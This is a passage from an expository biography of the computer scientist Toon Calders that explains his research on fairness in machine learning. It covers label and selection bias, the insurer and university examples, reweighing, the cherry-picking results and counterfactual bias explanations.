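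Some people in the data may have received a label they did not deserve, which is called label bias. For example, an employment agency might use records of past hiring to suggest jobs to people. If companies have unfairly refused to put women on their boards, the agency's model will learn not to suggest board positions to women. Label bias affects labels that record someone's judgement, such as whether an applicant is suitable, but not labels that record a fact, such as whether a customer repaid a loan.

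Labels can also become outdated. A bank might use old records to guess which customers have high incomes, and exclude women from a special offer because they used to earn much less than men. Calders and Žliobaitė cite figures that put American women's earnings at 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979, and 81 cents in 2009. A model that ignores the old relationship between sex and income could therefore be fairer and more accurate.

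Even with correct labels, data can mislead a model if the people in it don't represent the population. If the police routinely test young drivers for alcohol but stop people over 40 only when they have good reason to suspect them, many of the older women they test will be drunk, and a model could conclude that women over 40 are especially dangerous. This is selection bias, in which people's features affect whether they appear in the data.

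Finally, the data may lack an important attribute. Calders and Žliobaitė describe an insurer with eight customers, four of whom drive aggressively. Three of the aggressive drivers are high-risk, and none of the calm ones are. The insurer can't observe how people drive, but it knows their sex. Three of the four men drive aggressively, compared with one of the four women, and two of the men and one of the women are high-risk. If the insurer bases its premiums on sex, it charges the calm man more than the aggressive woman. This makes statistical sense but may be illegal, because the insurer judges the man by the average for men.

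Training separate models for men and women does not avoid such problems if the labels are biased. If a university used to require 70 points from men and 80 from women, each model will learn the threshold for its own group. They will then reject a woman with 75 points but accept a man with the same score.

The chapter also defines discrimination differently from Calders's earlier papers, which measured it by comparing two groups. In the chapter, a classifier discriminates if it gives different labels to two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute, or also in irrelevant characteristics such as whether they wear a skirt. This is closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but it is harder to measure because hardly anyone has such a match in data with many attributes. Calders and Žliobaitė list how to decide who counts as similar among the urgent open problems.

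### From restricting data to checking their use

In the closing chapter, Custers and the other three editors consider what the law should do. The usual protections limit who has access to data, remove names, or require organisations to state their purpose in advance. The editors argue that data mining increasingly makes all of these ineffective. If people withhold a fact about themselves, an algorithm can often predict it from the rest of their data. Removing names doesn't help much either, because if anonymous records show that drivers of white cars have fewer accidents, an insurer can apply this to any named customer with a white car. And organisations can't state in advance the purpose of a search for unexpected patterns.

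They recommend looking more closely at how organisations use data and holding them accountable afterwards. Organisations would have to be open about their methods, and auditors would search their past decisions for discrimination. In *Responsibly Innovating Data Mining and Profiling Tools*, Custers and Schermer (2014) present this change of focus as one of the project's main results.

The editors still want algorithms that avoid discrimination by design, but they admit that none of the techniques in the book can guarantee that a model would hold up in court. They expect a race like the one between spammers and spam filters, in which discrimination becomes subtler as detection improves. This can happen without companies intending it, because as long as ethnicity stands in for something useful that they can't observe, a more accurate model will tend to use it, directly or indirectly. Auditors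 may also need to know people's ethnicity, which creates a privacy problem.

The editors also worry about groups that no law protects. An algorithm may disadvantage people because of some combination of traits, and these people may be scattered across society and not know they have anything in common. The editors are still wary of banning such analyses, partly because a computer's decisions are easier to monitor and review than a human official's.

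### Brussels and the return to Antwerp

In December 2012, shortly before the book came out, Calders became an associate professor at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, where he held the chair in business intelligence, the analysis of an organisation's data to support its decisions. He lists five doctoral students from these years whom he supervised jointly, three with colleagues at Aalborg University in Denmark and two with colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in Barcelona.

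The University of Antwerp became Calders's main employer again in February 2016. He returned as a full professor, according to his biography for a 2019 conference. He kept a part-time post in Brussels until at least late September 2016, but it is unclear when it ended.

Besides fairness, Calders also worked in this period on finding patterns in networks whose members interact repeatedly. The order of the interactions matters. If Ann writes to Ben on Monday and Ben writes to Carla on Tuesday, news can travel from Ann to Carla, but not if Ben writes first. From 2018 to 2021 he led a project on such patterns with David Martens, an Antwerp colleague, using data on payments and microfinance.

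Calders also worked on process mining, which analyses the logs that business systems keep, such as records of who requested and approved leave. According to the University of Antwerp, he and his doctoral student Stephen Pauwels won the Business Process Intelligence challenge in 2018. They used a statistical model of normal behaviour to detect and explain year-to-year changes in how an organisation handled grant applications.

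### Fair insurance premiums

His next large fairness project, planned to last three years, was with the insurer AXA. The University of Antwerp advertised a doctoral position on fairness with "one of the largest insurance companies of the world", to start in early 2020. This was almost certainly the same project, which suggests that the two sides had agreed on it by 2019 and that it ran until about 2023. AXA wanted to prepare for stricter European rules on automated decisions, while Calders wanted to test fairness research, which he thought had remained very academic, on real cases.

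Calders started from the view that no single definition of fairness fits every situation, so part of the task was to work out one that suited AXA. In the AXA Research Fund's *Fairness in AI*, he rejects the simplest test, which requires equal shares of men and women to get a low premium (a discrimination score of zero), because sex correlates with accidents. If one group really has more accidents, equal shares would make the other group pay for them.

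He proposed comparing people who pay a similar premium. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are in the high band, and 30 of the men but only 10 of the women have an accident. The women are paying for more risk than they present, so the system is biased against them. This test needs a factual outcome, such as whether someone had an accident. Employers usually lack such an outcome because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

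The test gives awkward results for the eight customers from the 2013 chapter, however. If the insurer charges them all the same, half of the men and a quarter of the women in that single band are high-risk, so the test shows a bias against women. If it charges all men more than all women, the test shows no bias, because no band contains both sexes. Yet Calders and Žliobaitė had described charging by sex as potentially illegal discrimination. A better measure of how people drive would ease this conflict, but the insurer in their example didn't have one.

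Ethnic discrimination is even harder to test for, because insurers don't record ethnicity. A model could still discriminate through names, schools or neighbourhoods. Calders planned to create a synthetic population of artificial customer profiles and run AXA's algorithms on it. This would show whether the algorithms charge some ethnic groups more, provided the profiles are realistic. But the profiles would have no accident data, so the comparison within a premium band would require further assumptions about risk.

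## Research on the limits of fairness measures, and present roles, 2020 to 2026

The AXA project also funded Marco Favier, an Antwerp researcher whose work with Calders was more theoretical. In most research on fair classification, including Calders's early papers, researchers had picked a measure of fairness and then looked for the most accurate model that scored well on it. Calders calls this the "old way" in *Unfair you say?*, the slides for a 2024 keynote.

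Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative in *How to be fair?*, whose journal version dates from December 2023. They imagine a fair world that nobody can observe and a biased process that distorted it into the data we have. They consider a model good if it would be accurate in the fair world. This removes the Eindhoven papers' trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which arose from treating biased labels as the truth. But it requires stating what the fair world looks like and how the data became biased.

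### What data can and can't rule out

Calders had described label bias and selection bias in 2013, and the new paper defines them mathematically. Label bias flips some people's labels, and selection bias leaves some people out of the data. In both cases, the probability that a person is affected depends only on their group and the label they deserved.

Favier and colleagues describe real cases of label bias and selection bias. An American health care algorithm showed label bias because it used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their needs. Hospitals had historically spent less on black patients with the same needs, so black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The data behind its risk model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have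 been quicker to report foreigners than Dutch people, which would have introduced selection bias.

The paper also considers two versions of the fair world. Under statistical parity, the same share of each group deserves the good label. Under "We're All Equal", people with the same features are equally likely to deserve it regardless of group, but the groups may differ in their features.

That gives four combinations, and one can test some of them against the data. For example, one of the paper's made-up datasets records how many people with each degree received the good label.

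| Degree | Men with the good label | Women with the good label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

This can't be a world of statistical parity with label bias, if the percentages are exact and deserving people are still more likely to get the good label than undeserving ones. Every man with a doctorate has the good label, so no deserving man can have lost it. No man with a bachelor's degree has it, so no man can have received it undeservedly. Therefore 71% of the men deserve it. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have the good label, so at most a third of deserving women can have lost it. Only ten of the 37 women have it, so at most 15, or 41%, deserve it. Statistical parity would require the same share of men and women to be deserving.

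The "We're All Equal" assumption, combined with label bias, fits the same data perfectly. At every level, the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, as we would see if men and women with the same degree were equally deserving but one in three deserving women had lost the positive label.

| Fair world | Bias | What the data must look like |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Label bias | The ranges of possible deserving shares for the two groups overlap |
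| Statistical parity | Selection bias | Anything |
| We're All Equal | Label bias | Plotted against each other, the men's and women's rates lie on a straight line |
| We're All Equal | Selection bias | The women's odds (good labels divided by bad ones) are a fixed multiple of the men's |

Data can refute three of the combinations, but never the combination of statistical parity and selection bias, because one can always imagine missing people who would even out the groups. Passing a test also proves little, since many different amounts of bias usually fit the same data.

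Favier and colleagues admit that the tests are hard to use in practice. They require exact probabilities for every kind of person, some of the conditions are unrealistically strict, and real bias may depend on more than group and label. I'd treat the tests only as a consistency check.

### How a fairness constraint can discriminate

Calders's keynote has a small example of the combination that no data can refute. In a population of four women and four men, two of each are qualified for a job. One unqualified woman and one qualified man don't apply, so two thirds of the women in the sample are qualified, but only one third of the men are. The last row of the table shows the result of reweighing, the method from Eindhoven that gives each person a weight.

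| | Qualified women | Unqualified women | Qualified men | Unqualified men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sample | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sample after reweighing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A perfect classifier would accept two of the three women and one of the three men, so its discrimination score on the sample is 33% even though it classifies everyone correctly. To reach a score of zero without accepting everyone or no one, a classifier must discriminate against women, either by turning away a qualified woman or by accepting an unqualified man while rejecting the unqualified woman.

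Calders says people make a logical error when they assume that sex and qualification are unrelated in the fair world and conclude that, even on data where the two are related, predictions should be unrelated to sex. The conclusion doesn't follow if the applicants in the data aren't representative. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection bias makes only one group look worse than it is, even the correct model will usually have a discrimination score above zero on the biased data.

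Unlike selection bias, label bias leaves the same people in the data. If statistical parity holds in the fair world, the correct model also has a statistical parity difference of zero on the biased data. Aiming for zero therefore makes sense, though a method still has to correct the right people's labels. This explains the results of a 2019 simulation in which Wick and colleagues added bias to fair data. Fairness methods made models more accurate on the original labels when the bias was in the labels, but most of them overcorrected under selection bias.

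Reweighing restores the population's proportions in the example, and Favier and colleagues show that it exactly reverses one form of selection bias. Kamiran and Calders had presented the method as a general remedy for discriminatory data. But in the new paper's simulations, it did worse than expected even under selection bias. Favier and colleagues could not explain this, but suspected that random forests, the type of classifier they used, respond weakly to weights.

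### Mistakes on purpose

Even with the right assumptions, optimising a fairness measure can have bad side effects. In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) study one called cherry-picking, in which a model accepts someone while rejecting a more promising candidate from the same group. The paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in July 2025.

Their main example is a university that must have the same precision for men and women, meaning that the same share of admitted men and admitted women must graduate. Suppose that two thirds of the men it admits graduate. It is stricter with women and admits only 40, of whom 36 graduate. It could bring the women's share down to two thirds by lowering its standard for them and admitting 56 more, half of whom would graduate, for a total of 64 graduates out of 96. It could also do so by admitting 14 more women who are certain to drop out,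 for a total of 36 graduates out of 54. The second option is plainly worse for women, but both satisfy the fairness measure equally well.

An optimiser may select the second option even if no one intends it. If the university counts each graduate as a gain of 1 and each admission as a loss of 0.75, lowering the bar gives 64 − 72 = −8, and admitting the 14 women gives 36 − 40.5 = −4.5. Admitting no women gives 0, which is better than either. Favier and Calders get the same result in their version of the example, and note that other ways of valuing admissions could make cherry-picking the best option overall.

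Their theorems cover any procedure that maximises a model's performance minus the gap between two groups on some measure. If the measure is the share of people accepted, as in the discrimination score, there is always an optimal model that doesn't cherry-pick. The same holds for the true positive rate or the true negative rate on its own. Setting a separate threshold for each group can produce such a model.

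There is no such guarantee for measures, such as precision or accuracy, that rise whenever a model gets better at recognising either deserving or undeserving people. Under some technical conditions, Favier and Calders prove that for each of these measures there are groups, and a way of scoring performance, for which every optimal model cherry-picks. Equalising the quality of decisions can mean making them worse for one group, and choosing the wrong people may be the way to do that with the least loss of performance.

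The proof uses cake-cutting, the mathematics of dividing something among people who value its parts differently. The dataset corresponds to the cake and each label to a guest, who values the people likely to deserve that label. Results about which divisions of a cake are possible therefore also show which classifiers are possible.

Equalised odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups, can also force a model to make mistakes. Hardt and colleagues showed this in 2016, and Calders used the result in his keynote. Suppose a model that accepts 20% of unqualified applicants in each group can accept 80% of qualified men but only 60% of qualified women. If it is also more accurate for men at every other threshold, the only way to equalise the rates is to make it less accurate for men. It then has to reject some men with high scores while accepting others with lower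 scores.

No one knows how often this happens in practice. The proof uses groups and a performance score chosen for the purpose, with a minority so small that changing the majority's model isn't worthwhile. Favier and Calders expect the problem to be fairly common because data on minorities are often poorer, but measuring it would require almost perfect knowledge of the true probabilities.

In *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, a short summary of the work, Favier and Calders (2024) write that fairness measures are necessary for evaluating a model but stop being reliable once they become the target. They recommend first training a model whose probabilities are accurate, then adjusting the threshold for each group openly, as a policy decision. Separate thresholds for men and women use a person's sex in the decision itself, which Calders had wanted to avoid in 2011, partly for legal reasons.

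### Explaining where a difference comes from

In his keynote, Calders also showed that two fairness methods can score equally well on the same data while working in very different ways. Judging a model therefore requires knowing how it reaches its decisions as well as its score. He worked on this with David Martens and Sofie Goethals, both in Antwerp's department of engineering management.

In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) use counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as "if you had been a man, you would have received the loan". To find direct discrimination, they count how many rejected people a model would accept if only their sex changed. To find indirect discrimination, they train a model on data that leaves out sex, then change each of the other attributes in turn. If changing height would have led to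 100% of rejected women being hired but only 10% of rejected men, height gets a score of 90%.

They illustrate this with ten pupils and a model that predicts failure for anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. It predicts failure for four of the five girls and three of the five boys. Changing schools would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so school gets the highest score, 67%. Hobbies get zero because the model ignores them. Yet the older formula for explainable discrimination, which Calders had helped develop, would excuse the whole 20-point gap between boys and girls, simply because they have different hobbies.

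The most striking result came from real data on pupils at two schools. Girls had a higher average grade than boys, 12.25 against 11.41, and did better within each school. But more of them attended the school with the lower average. The table shows how many pupils a model predicted would score above average.

| Model trained | Boys | Girls | Gap in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With all attributes | 61.0% | 56.6% | 4.3 | 73.85% |
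| Without sex | 64.6% | 53.1% | 11.5 | 71.28% |
| Without sex or school | 65.9% | 59.3% | 6.6 | 70.26% |

The first model's direct use of sex slightly favoured girls. Three boys would have got a better prediction if they had been girls, while no girl would have got a better one as a boy. The model still put girls at a disadvantage overall because of their school. Removing sex took away the advantage but left the disadvantage, so the gap more than doubled. Deleting the sensitive attribute therefore did harm in this case, whereas the redlining effect had shown only that it may not help.

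The method changes only one attribute at a time, so it misses decisions that depend on a combination of attributes. It also needs enough rejected people in each group. It can't settle whether using an attribute such as school is justified, a question Goethals and colleagues leave to policymakers.

### Language models and auditing

Calders also studied fairness in language models and text classification in these years, according to his publication list on dblp. In 2022, he, Ewoenam Tokpo, Pieter Delobelle and Bettina Berendt compared measures of bias in pre-trained language models. In 2023, they studied how far reducing gender bias inside such a model helps when it is used to classify texts. Calders and Tokpo also developed ways to generate counterfactual versions of texts automatically, as extra training data. A 2025 paper with Irene van Blerck and others examines gender bias in stories that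 language models write about heroes and heroines.

Calders and Daphne Lenders published a dataset in 2023 that has both biased and unbiased labels for the same cases. Researchers can use it to check a fairness method against the labels people should have received, which Kamiran and Calders could not do in 2011. According to Favier and colleagues, experiments with the dataset support the view that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness comes from measuring both on biased data. In 2025 Lenders and Calders published a checklist of what users need from interactive tools for auditing bias, and an evaluation of existing tools. They also worked with Dino Pedreschi and others on classifiers that abstain from some decisions and leave them to a human.

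### Present roles and public statements

Calders is a professor in Antwerp's Faculty of Science and leads the Antwerp Center for Responsible AI (ACRAI) with Martens. The center brings together researchers from six faculties, including lawyers and philosophers. The University of Antwerp announced its launch, probably in 2023, in *Laat ethische beslissingen rond AI niet alleen aan bedrijven over* ("Don't leave ethical decisions about AI to companies alone"). The announcement proposes that every Flemish degree programme that teaches AI should offer a course on its ethics. In it, Calders says he hopes the center will raise awareness of the problems and offer solutions.

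The University of Antwerp lists two other commitments for Calders that run until 2028. He takes part in the second cycle of the Flanders AI Research Program, in which five universities and six research centers work on topics including responsible AI. He also sits on the ethics advisory board of BIGDATPOL, a European Research Council project on the conditions under which police should use big data. His term on the board runs from May 2024 to August 2028.

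His public statements mostly concern bias and how to deal with it. He concludes in the keynote that a "fully technological solution to fairness" is impossible, because people have to decide what a fair world looks like and how the data became biased. On the last slide, he defines ethical machine learning as "maximizing accuracy in a fair world".

He sounded more optimistic about data when Wouters (2024) interviewed him for *Using AI against racist robots*, an article on the university's website. He said that the larger the database, "the smaller the chances that minorities remain invisible", which reduces the risk of discrimination. That is true when a model performs badly for a group because it was trained on too few examples, as with face recognition trained mostly on white faces. But his research shows that size doesn't help with the other problems. If citizens report foreigners more often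 than Dutch people, for example, collecting more tips won't remove the bias.
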